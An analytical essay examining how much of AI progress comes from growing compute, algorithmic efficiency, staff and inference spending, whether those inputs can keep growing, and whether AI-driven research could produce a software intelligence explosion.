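He also pointed out that a new design can be better on a measure the old chart leaves out. Smaller disk drives initially held less data than larger ones, so they looked inferior on a chart of capacity. Makers of portable computers bought them for their size and weight, and the drives later improved enough to take over older markets. Foster's curves can compare two technologies only if buyers want the same thing from both.

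### Common mistakes in measuring effort

The simplest mistake is to measure effort in money without adjusting for what the money buys. If wages rise by 5% a year, a laboratory with constant staff and constant progress spends about eight times as much after 43 years. Someone who divided its progress by its spending would conclude that its research productivity had fallen by seven-eighths. Erdil and colleagues note that adjusting for economy-wide wages doesn't fully solve the problem, because doubling the budget of a large field can drive up its specialists' pay, and the extra people hired may be less productive than those already there. With computing the error goes the other way, because the price of a calculation keeps falling, so constant spending buys more each year. This matters when measuring the effort invested in AI.

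Analysts also confuse yearly effort with total effort. The two grow at the same rate while yearly effort grows exponentially, so the confusion does no harm until that growth stops. If a field then keeps its budget constant and continues to improve, progress seems to happen without any increase in effort when plotted against the yearly figure. The analyst may conclude that effort was never important, even though total effort was still rising every year. Yearly effort is the correct measure for research productivity, and total effort for an experience curve.

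Which of the two drives progress can also vary from case to case. Ford's armoured car kept getting cheaper to build after production fell, as a curve based on total production predicts. Lafond and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Boeing's Seattle plant, where productivity on the B-17 bomber stopped rising when Boeing scaled down production, but they found that this case was not typical of their data.

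A correlation between effort and progress doesn't prove that effort caused the progress. Fast progress can also increase effort, because investors put money into fields that are already advancing quickly. A third factor can drive both. Cheaper computers, for instance, make research in many fields more productive and attract more people to it. When effort and progress have both grown smoothly for decades, the trends alone can't show which came first. It is more useful to find a sudden change in funding caused by something unrelated to the research, such as a war or a government budget crisis, and check whether progress changed afterwards.

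## How much of AI progress comes from growing inputs

No war or budget crisis has interrupted AI research since METR's series began in 2019, so nobody has seen what happens to AI progress when effort stops growing. Forecasters have to estimate this from how fast each input has grown and how much progress it seems to produce.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable AI models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, a figure many later papers use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. By Epoch AI's estimate, this spending is growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. Some of the money pays for answering customers' requests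 rather than for research.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate OpenAI's research compute (training and experiments) from 2018 to 2025. It grew at nearly the same rate as METR's time horizon, or about 3.3 times a year on the original trend of doubling every seven months. To convert dollars into calculations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and how heavily it used them. Outsiders also know much more about some companies than others. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, but Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is less certain.

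Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a dollar buys about 30% more calculation on AI chips each year. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and chips contribute a factor of 1.3, spending has to grow more than threefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about four-fifths of the growth and better hardware for one-fifth.

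Estimates of staff growth differ a lot. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% (2.4-fold) a year since ChatGPT's release. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI. Over three years, the first rate multiplies staff by about 14 and the second by about 4.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

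Companies also need less compute each year to reach the same result. Researchers combine the two trends into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If a company uses four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

Nobody can directly observe the efficiency gain from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth left over after accounting for inputs. Any error in measuring compute's contribution therefore carries over into the estimate for algorithms.

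The method that Ho and colleagues used for their capability index shows how large the effect can be. They took families of Meta's Llama models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, and measured how much capability C rises with the logarithm of compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The slope k averaged 0.168. The term b, which represents the quality of the algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing that increase by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell roughly sixfold each year.

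The three Llama families gave different slopes, though. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 implies a fourfold saving each year, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 implies a twentyfold saving. A lower slope raises the estimate because it attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms and makes each unit of that progress equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues trusted the Llama 3.1 figure least but had no strong reason to drop it.

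The same numbers allow a first estimate of how much AI progress comes from compute. With k at 0.168, compute growing 4.1-fold a year adds 0.24 to the index, and algorithms add 0.30. The sum of 0.54 is close to the 0.55 that leading models gained. On these figures compute's share is 44%, but it would be 30% with the slope from Llama 3.1 and 52% with the slope from Llama 2.

Estimates also differ because researchers count different models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Across capability levels from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. When a reader on LessWrong questioned some of the models, the author defended the fast pace by pointing to three levels that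 didn't include them and still showed reductions of 16- to 26-fold.

Much of this speed is available only to followers. A company can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level. Estimating the rate of progress from only a couple of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month, that fivefold saving would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a year.

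Estimates also depend on the period they cover. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates include some of the gains from reasoning models, which Epoch AI puts at about a tenfold saving in compute on some science and mathematics tests. The 2024 paper also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the paper's estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. In Epoch AI's review, one of the paper's authors calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

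The last column of the table shows what share of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, comes from training compute under each estimate. It assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly compute saving | Range | Share due to training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 56% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 53% |
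| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 44% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 38% |
| MIRI, expected catch-up in the next year | 20× | 2× to 200× | 32% |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simply assumes that half of recent AI progress came from compute and half from software. Given these ranges, we can't improve much on that assumption. But even a reliable split would not show how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because better methods may depend on more compute.

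### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the efficiency gains to particular inventions. They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and swapped modern components for older ones to measure how much more compute the older versions needed. Most modern components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total saving at small scale stayed below a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 paper had estimated a factor of 22,000.

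Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained both designs at increasing sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the advantage grows to 352-fold. The benefit of a second change also grew with scale. Around 2022, developers learned to put a larger share of extra compute into training data and less into model size, which the researchers estimate was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else they included contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

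On this account, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after its invention because companies kept using more compute. A chart of efficiency against time would show steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything since. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Models that split their work among specialised sub-networks gain 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two.

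If 88% of the efficiency gain needed larger scale, about 96% of the growth in effective compute needed growth in compute. Much of that 96% also depended on invention, because without the Transformer the extra compute would have achieved far less. Compute and invention multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to split the growth between them.

The main weakness is the extrapolation from the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 calculations, to about 10^22, where the 352-fold figure applies. Over that range, a small error in the measured slope has a large effect. The team also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress. Epoch AI points out that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to scale.

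*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reading, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they planned to use them at that scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that save compute at a fixed size. We think this doesn't change the historical accounting but weakens any forecast that algorithmic progress would stall as soon as compute growth did.

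### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues go further and derive how fast METR's time horizon should grow for a given growth in compute. Their first equation says that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A·C)

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is an unknown function. The second equation is Jones's law with experimental compute, E, as the research effort, so in the steady state A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If a company's training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, this becomes

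g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)·g

Both g_Y and g were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, with Y proportional to (A·C)^γ. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow horizon growth "somewhat" and companies partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In this model, companies can't compensate that way because algorithmic research also runs on compute.

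We can check the size of the result using the paper's estimate of about 0.454 for γ and an estimate it cites of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, g is ln 4, or 1.39, and g_Y is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 1.39, or 1.23. The horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven. All these inputs are rough, so part of the agreement may be luck.

As with experience curves, we can't conclude that one series drives another just because both have grown smoothly, so the model needs support from comparisons of different amounts of compute at a fixed date.

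### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues made this comparison using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same but training compute differs widely, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

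They gave each combination of model and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 points. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). But the points flattened at the top instead of following the predicted straight line.

The flattening may come from how Meta trained its models. All three sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues used a standard formula to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have given the same training result. The R² rose to 0.949. A curve that could flatten fit better still, with an R² of 0.972, so some of the flattening may be real. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

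We give this test less weight than its R² of 0.949 suggests, because it covers only the first equation. It shows that more training compute lengthens horizons when the algorithms stay the same, which few people doubted. The forecast depends equally on whether experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, which the test does not cover.

The slope may also be unusual. The index results from Ho and colleagues imply a γ of 0.44 for Llama 3.1, almost the same as the value here, but 0.66 for the first Llama models and 0.74 for Llama 2. This variation makes the 3.5-fold estimate of algorithmic progress unreliable. The forecast is more reliable because it uses only the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. It requires γ to be constant but doesn't depend on its value.

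### What slower compute growth would do

Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to 1.5-fold. In logarithms the growth rate falls from 1.386 to 0.405, or 29% of its old value. The horizon's growth rate falls by the same proportion, so a doubling time of seven months becomes

7 × 1.386/0.405 ≈ 24 months

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about one working month, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would take a little over two years if each doubling takes seven months, and more than seven and a half years if each takes 24 months.

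The change would not be immediate, because algorithmic progress takes time to adjust when growth in experiments slows. We estimate that this delay would allow a bit less than one extra doubling (taking λ = 1). Staff growth can also soften the slowdown. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give researchers about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one-third. With these weights, halving the growth of compute reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In our example, the doubling time would be about 18 months instead of 24 if staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

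Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slow.

| Milestone | If the old trend continues | Under OpenAI's projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | the trend's date | 7 years later |

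The second milestone is delayed more because AI models reach a given task length later at 80% success than at 50%, so more of the doublings it needs fall in the slow period. The same applies to longer tasks. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that flattens, even one-week tasks at 50% success were delayed by seven years instead of two.

These dates already look too late, mainly because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend the forecast started from, rather than because of compute.

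### Whether compute sped up after 2024

The faster growth since 2024 is the best available test of the proportionality because it is a rare change in the growth rate. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, horizons grew 1.75 times as fast. For the proportionality to hold, compute growth would have had to rise from 4-fold to about 11-fold a year.

Nothing in the record shows a rise that large. OpenAI's research compute grew at a nearly constant percentage rate through 2025. Its total spending has been growing about threefold a year, which implies about fourfold growth in compute because hardware is also getting cheaper. The same calculation gives about fivefold for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a recent year.

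Over two years, the faster pace gives about two and a half more doublings than the slower one. Reasoning models explain part of that gap. If they were worth a tenfold gain in effective compute, then with a γ of 0.454 the horizon would grow 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. The rest could come from better training data, from longer reasoning on each task, or from growth in compute that the public figures miss. But a sudden gain like this doesn't follow from the model, in which algorithmic progress rises smoothly with experimental compute.

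Whitfill and colleagues' model mainly assumes that labour, whether human or artificial, does not limit algorithmic research, and they say their forecast holds only while that is approximately true. More recent evidence from Anthropic goes against this assumption. METR's review of the company found its models improving about twice as fast as before. According to Globaia, METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance to researchers accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

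The series also comes from a single company, OpenAI, which published results and hired staff from its competitors throughout. If its algorithms improved partly because of experiments at Google or Anthropic, its own compute is a poor measure of the effort behind those improvements. We therefore use the 24 months as a rough estimate of how much a general slowdown in compute could matter, and expect a smaller effect if only one company slowed down.

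### What each result costs

The model leaves out inference, the compute that an AI system uses each time it does a task. A company trains a system once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference on every request. If longer time horizons depend on ever more inference, an AI system might complete a month-long task in a test years before anyone can afford to use it for such tasks.

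In December 2025, Ord looked for signs of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He divided the cost of an AI attempt by the time a person would need for the same task, to get an hourly rate he could compare with an engineer's $120. METR had published a chart showing how the length of task that several models can complete grows with spending. Each model's curve has a point where the hourly rate is lowest, beyond which each extra dollar adds less.

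| Model | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve begins to level off |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 1.5-hour tasks |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference was partly driving METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart included few models, that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date.

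Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour, measured at each frontier model's 50% horizon, had not risen from one model to the next. Horizons also kept doubling about every three months when it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost. We find the capped result more convincing than the hourly rates, because it directly tests whether the trend depends on high spending.

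Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that AI systems use more compute per task partly because they now take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them. Only extra compute on tasks of the same size suggests that progress comes from scaling up inference.

Benchmarks with fixed questions remove that ambiguity. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three of them, using the lowest price available at each date from April 2024 to November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold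 a year, because companies moved to larger models and longer reasoning, which more than offset the savings.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Up to half of the measured progress may therefore have come from spending more per answer, although this is a correlation and more expensive models may also be better for other reasons. The questions hadn't become longer, so larger tasks can't explain the extra spending. The effect was much smaller for competition mathematics and software repairs.

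Ord's second argument is about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind reasoning models. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* introduces it as part of a year of essays on how improvements in AI require exponentially more compute. (With the γ of 0.454 and the same algorithms, a tenfold longer horizon takes about 160 times the training compute.) Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's calculation and replies to it.

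The data came from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, showing scores on a mathematics contest. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much, so matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more training. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning, so companies get the benefit only if they also pay for that reasoning on every task. As this kind of training approaches its limits, companies will be able to scale up only inference, and progress should slow.

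Epoch AI agrees that scaling up inference often looks more efficient than scaling up reinforcement learning, but doubts the 10,000 figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on only a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment at much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in compute.

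Epoch AI's stronger reply is that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates) to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen by a factor of three despite a higher price per token. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold a year. Epoch AI accepts that the decline may slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, which may exaggerate the savings.

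A forecast of when AI will do a task affordably can take the date when a system first succeeds and add the time it takes for the price to fall far enough. If the first system costs ten times too much and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the wait is 12 to 17 months. But the rate depends on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. At 1.7-fold a year, the wait would be more than four years.

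## Whether the inputs to AI can keep growing

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated how long science could keep growing faster than the population. In *Little Science, Big Science*, he calculated that the number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years since the seventeenth century, while the population took about 50 years to double. Science had already grown 100,000-fold, and he wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". That increase would take about 100 years at the same pace, so he concluded that exponential growth could last less than a century and expected it to slow into an S-curve well before then.

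In the United States, growth in research slowed almost at once, though the country hadn't run out of people. Research spending reached about 2.8% of GDP in 1964, then fell as a share of GDP for more than a decade, and passed its old peak for good only in the 2010s. Governments had found other uses for the money. The world was still far from Price's limit in 2018, when UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers, or about one person in 860. Calculations like Price's give the latest date at which growth can end, but it may end much sooner for a reason they leave out.

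### Price's arithmetic applied to AI spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American spenders, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the total is probably higher now. The table shows how large this spending would become if it kept growing by 77% a year, compared with American GDP, which was about $29 trillion in 2024 on official figures, if GDP grew by 5% a year including inflation.

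| Year | Spending by the four at 77% growth | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.4% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% |

All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and software, is now about 18% of GDP. If four companies' spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would match that share in 2030 and exceed the whole of US GDP in 2034. It would pass world GDP, which is nearly four times as large, less than three years later. At that rate spending grows a hundredfold in eight years, whereas Price estimated that science would take a century.

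So spending can't keep growing 77% a year for more than a few years, but it could keep growing more slowly. At 30% a year, the four would spend $1.6 trillion in 2029, a little over 4% of GDP, which is enormous but not absurd.

AI companies have been growing faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic is spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $40 billion, and that this rate is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, it would pass $2.5 trillion in 2029. A company can outgrow the industry only by taking a rising share of the world's chips. A company that starts with a tenth of the world's compute and grows its own fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.6-fold, would need all of it after a little over five years.

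A company can increase its training compute faster than its total compute for a while by shifting compute from experiments to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Switching all of it to training would give a one-time tenfold increase, equal to about 20 months of growth at the recent pace, and would leave no compute for the experiments that improve the algorithms.

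How far spending can grow depends on how much AI earns. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which is used to train better models. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year, but most of their money still comes from investors who expect revenue to grow far larger. If it falls short of their expectations, they have a reason to stop investing long before GDP limits spending.

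### Chips, power and construction time

Another reason Epoch AI expects growth in compute to slow is that larger projects take longer to build. The table gives its estimates of the lead time from planning an investment to using the result.

| What a laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
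| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The wait grows from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each adds about a year.

Long lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when nobody knows what it will earn. They would rather pay for one stage, see what it earns and then decide on the next. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Adding a year for each tenfold increase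 in scale only once would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because the delays accumulate from stage to stage.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, though elsewhere in the same article it uses a full year. It more recently estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year, so the slowdown had not shown up by autumn 2026. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because companies have just begun to reach the sizes at which the long waits apply.

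The power needs of the largest AI data centres are growing quickly. In 2025 the largest one that Epoch AI knew of was Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. By September 2026 it was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power needs kept tripling every year, they would reach around 25 gigawatts in 2029 and 230 in 2031, nearly half the average output of all American power stations. Companies can spread the work over many sites, and total electricity use has room to grow, since data centres of every kind used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency.

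Local opposition is another obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites The Economist, which counted at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Chips have the longest lead time. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, and OpenAI alone now has computing power equal to about 1.7 million of them. An investment of $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, which means new factories. TSMC therefore has to estimate now how much demand there will be in 2030 or 2031. If its estimate is too low, AI companies will find it hard to get enough chips, even by paying more.

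Even so, growth does not have to stop in the next year or two. In 2024 Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and communication delays, and judged that a training run of 2×10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10^26. To reach 2×10^29 by 2030, the largest run would have to grow a little over threefold a year, not far below the historical rate.

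### How earlier warnings turned out

In January 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*, the best-known forecast that growth in compute was about to slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that popularised deep learning in 2012, growth of about 5.3-fold a year. CSET argued that this couldn't continue because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models caused communication bottlenecks among thousands of processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun.

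Taken literally, the forecast was right. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold by Epoch AI's estimates, or 4.4-fold a year. At the old rate it would have grown about two and a half times more. But few readers told to expect a slowdown would have planned for a 1,600-fold increase. CSET also advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending their rivals on computing. It expected researchers to turn to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but companies mostly bet on more compute.

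The three obstacles were real, but money eased them all. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after the report, and investors became willing to pay for training runs that had looked too expensive. Hubbert's forecast for world oil had failed for a similar reason.

The amount of spending that investors consider plausible has also changed quickly. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip manufacturers and investors reacted with disbelief. At 77% growth, the four large companies would spend $8.3 trillion between 2026 and 2029. That total could mean Altman was early, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the 77% growth rate.

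Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections from September 2025, which have also risen since then. Press reports that month put OpenAI's planned server rental through 2030 at about $450 billion. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, though the two totals may not cover the same costs. The second total is about a third higher, but compute that grows fourfold a year increases by that much in about two and a half months, so the higher plan postpones the slowdown without preventing it.

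### AI systems as a source of effort

Price assumed that only people do research, and people take decades to raise and train. AI systems that could do the work would remove that limit, because companies can copy them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a company with enough compute to train a leading model could then use that compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. Each copy may do less work than one researcher. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

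Whether this supply of effort can sustain itself depends on the exponents in Jones's law,

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is now the quality of AI software. Suppose the computing hardware is fixed and AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient then allows twice as many AI researchers to run, so effort rises in proportion to A. Writing E = c·A, with c constant, and dividing by A gives the growth rate

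θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises, while a smaller λ makes growth fade. At λ/β = 1, software grows exponentially without outside help. The ratio for chips is about 5, well above 1, but chip progress never led to runaway growth because chips don't do the research that improves them.

Forethought illustrates both outcomes with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers instead of one. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. In the other, it takes one and a half times as many.

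| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, threefold rise | Months | Papers needed, 1.5-fold rise | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. With a threefold rise, λ/β is 0.63 and each doubling takes longer than the last. With a 1.5-fold rise, λ/β is 1.71 and the doublings speed up so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but nobody knows how far above today's systems those limits are.

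Progress can still be rapid at first if λ/β is below 1. At a ratio of 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, and progress would keep slowing after that.

### Estimates of the ratio

Forethought collects estimates of the ratio from research done by people. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then raises its figure for language models, perhaps by a factor of two, to account for improvements made after the main training, and raises it again for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Its final range is roughly 1 to 4.

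But compute was growing during the years those estimates cover. To allow for research with fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. It doesn't lower the range further because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers might also choose experiments better and stop unpromising ones early.

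These are reasonable replies, but the adjustments up and down are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both outcomes. Forethought considers a runaway "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it. Small-scale experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are some evidence against one, because the largest gains they found appeared only when compute grew. A researcher limited to small runs might miss the most valuable ideas.

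Training time is a separate obstacle, because a new model can take months to train however many AI researchers are available. Forethought answers that efficiency gains can shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third while increasing effective compute tenfold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every doubling in the faster example above took at least a month, doubling times would stop falling after the fourth doubling, and growth would become exponential.

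Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists tried to measure the loop directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (latest version September 2026). They multiply three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much higher capability adds to research effort. Progress speeds up on its own if the product exceeds 1.

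They set the first quantity at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both grown about threefold a year. The second is about 6.5, the number of points that multiplying efficiency by e (2.718) adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means that one extra index point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

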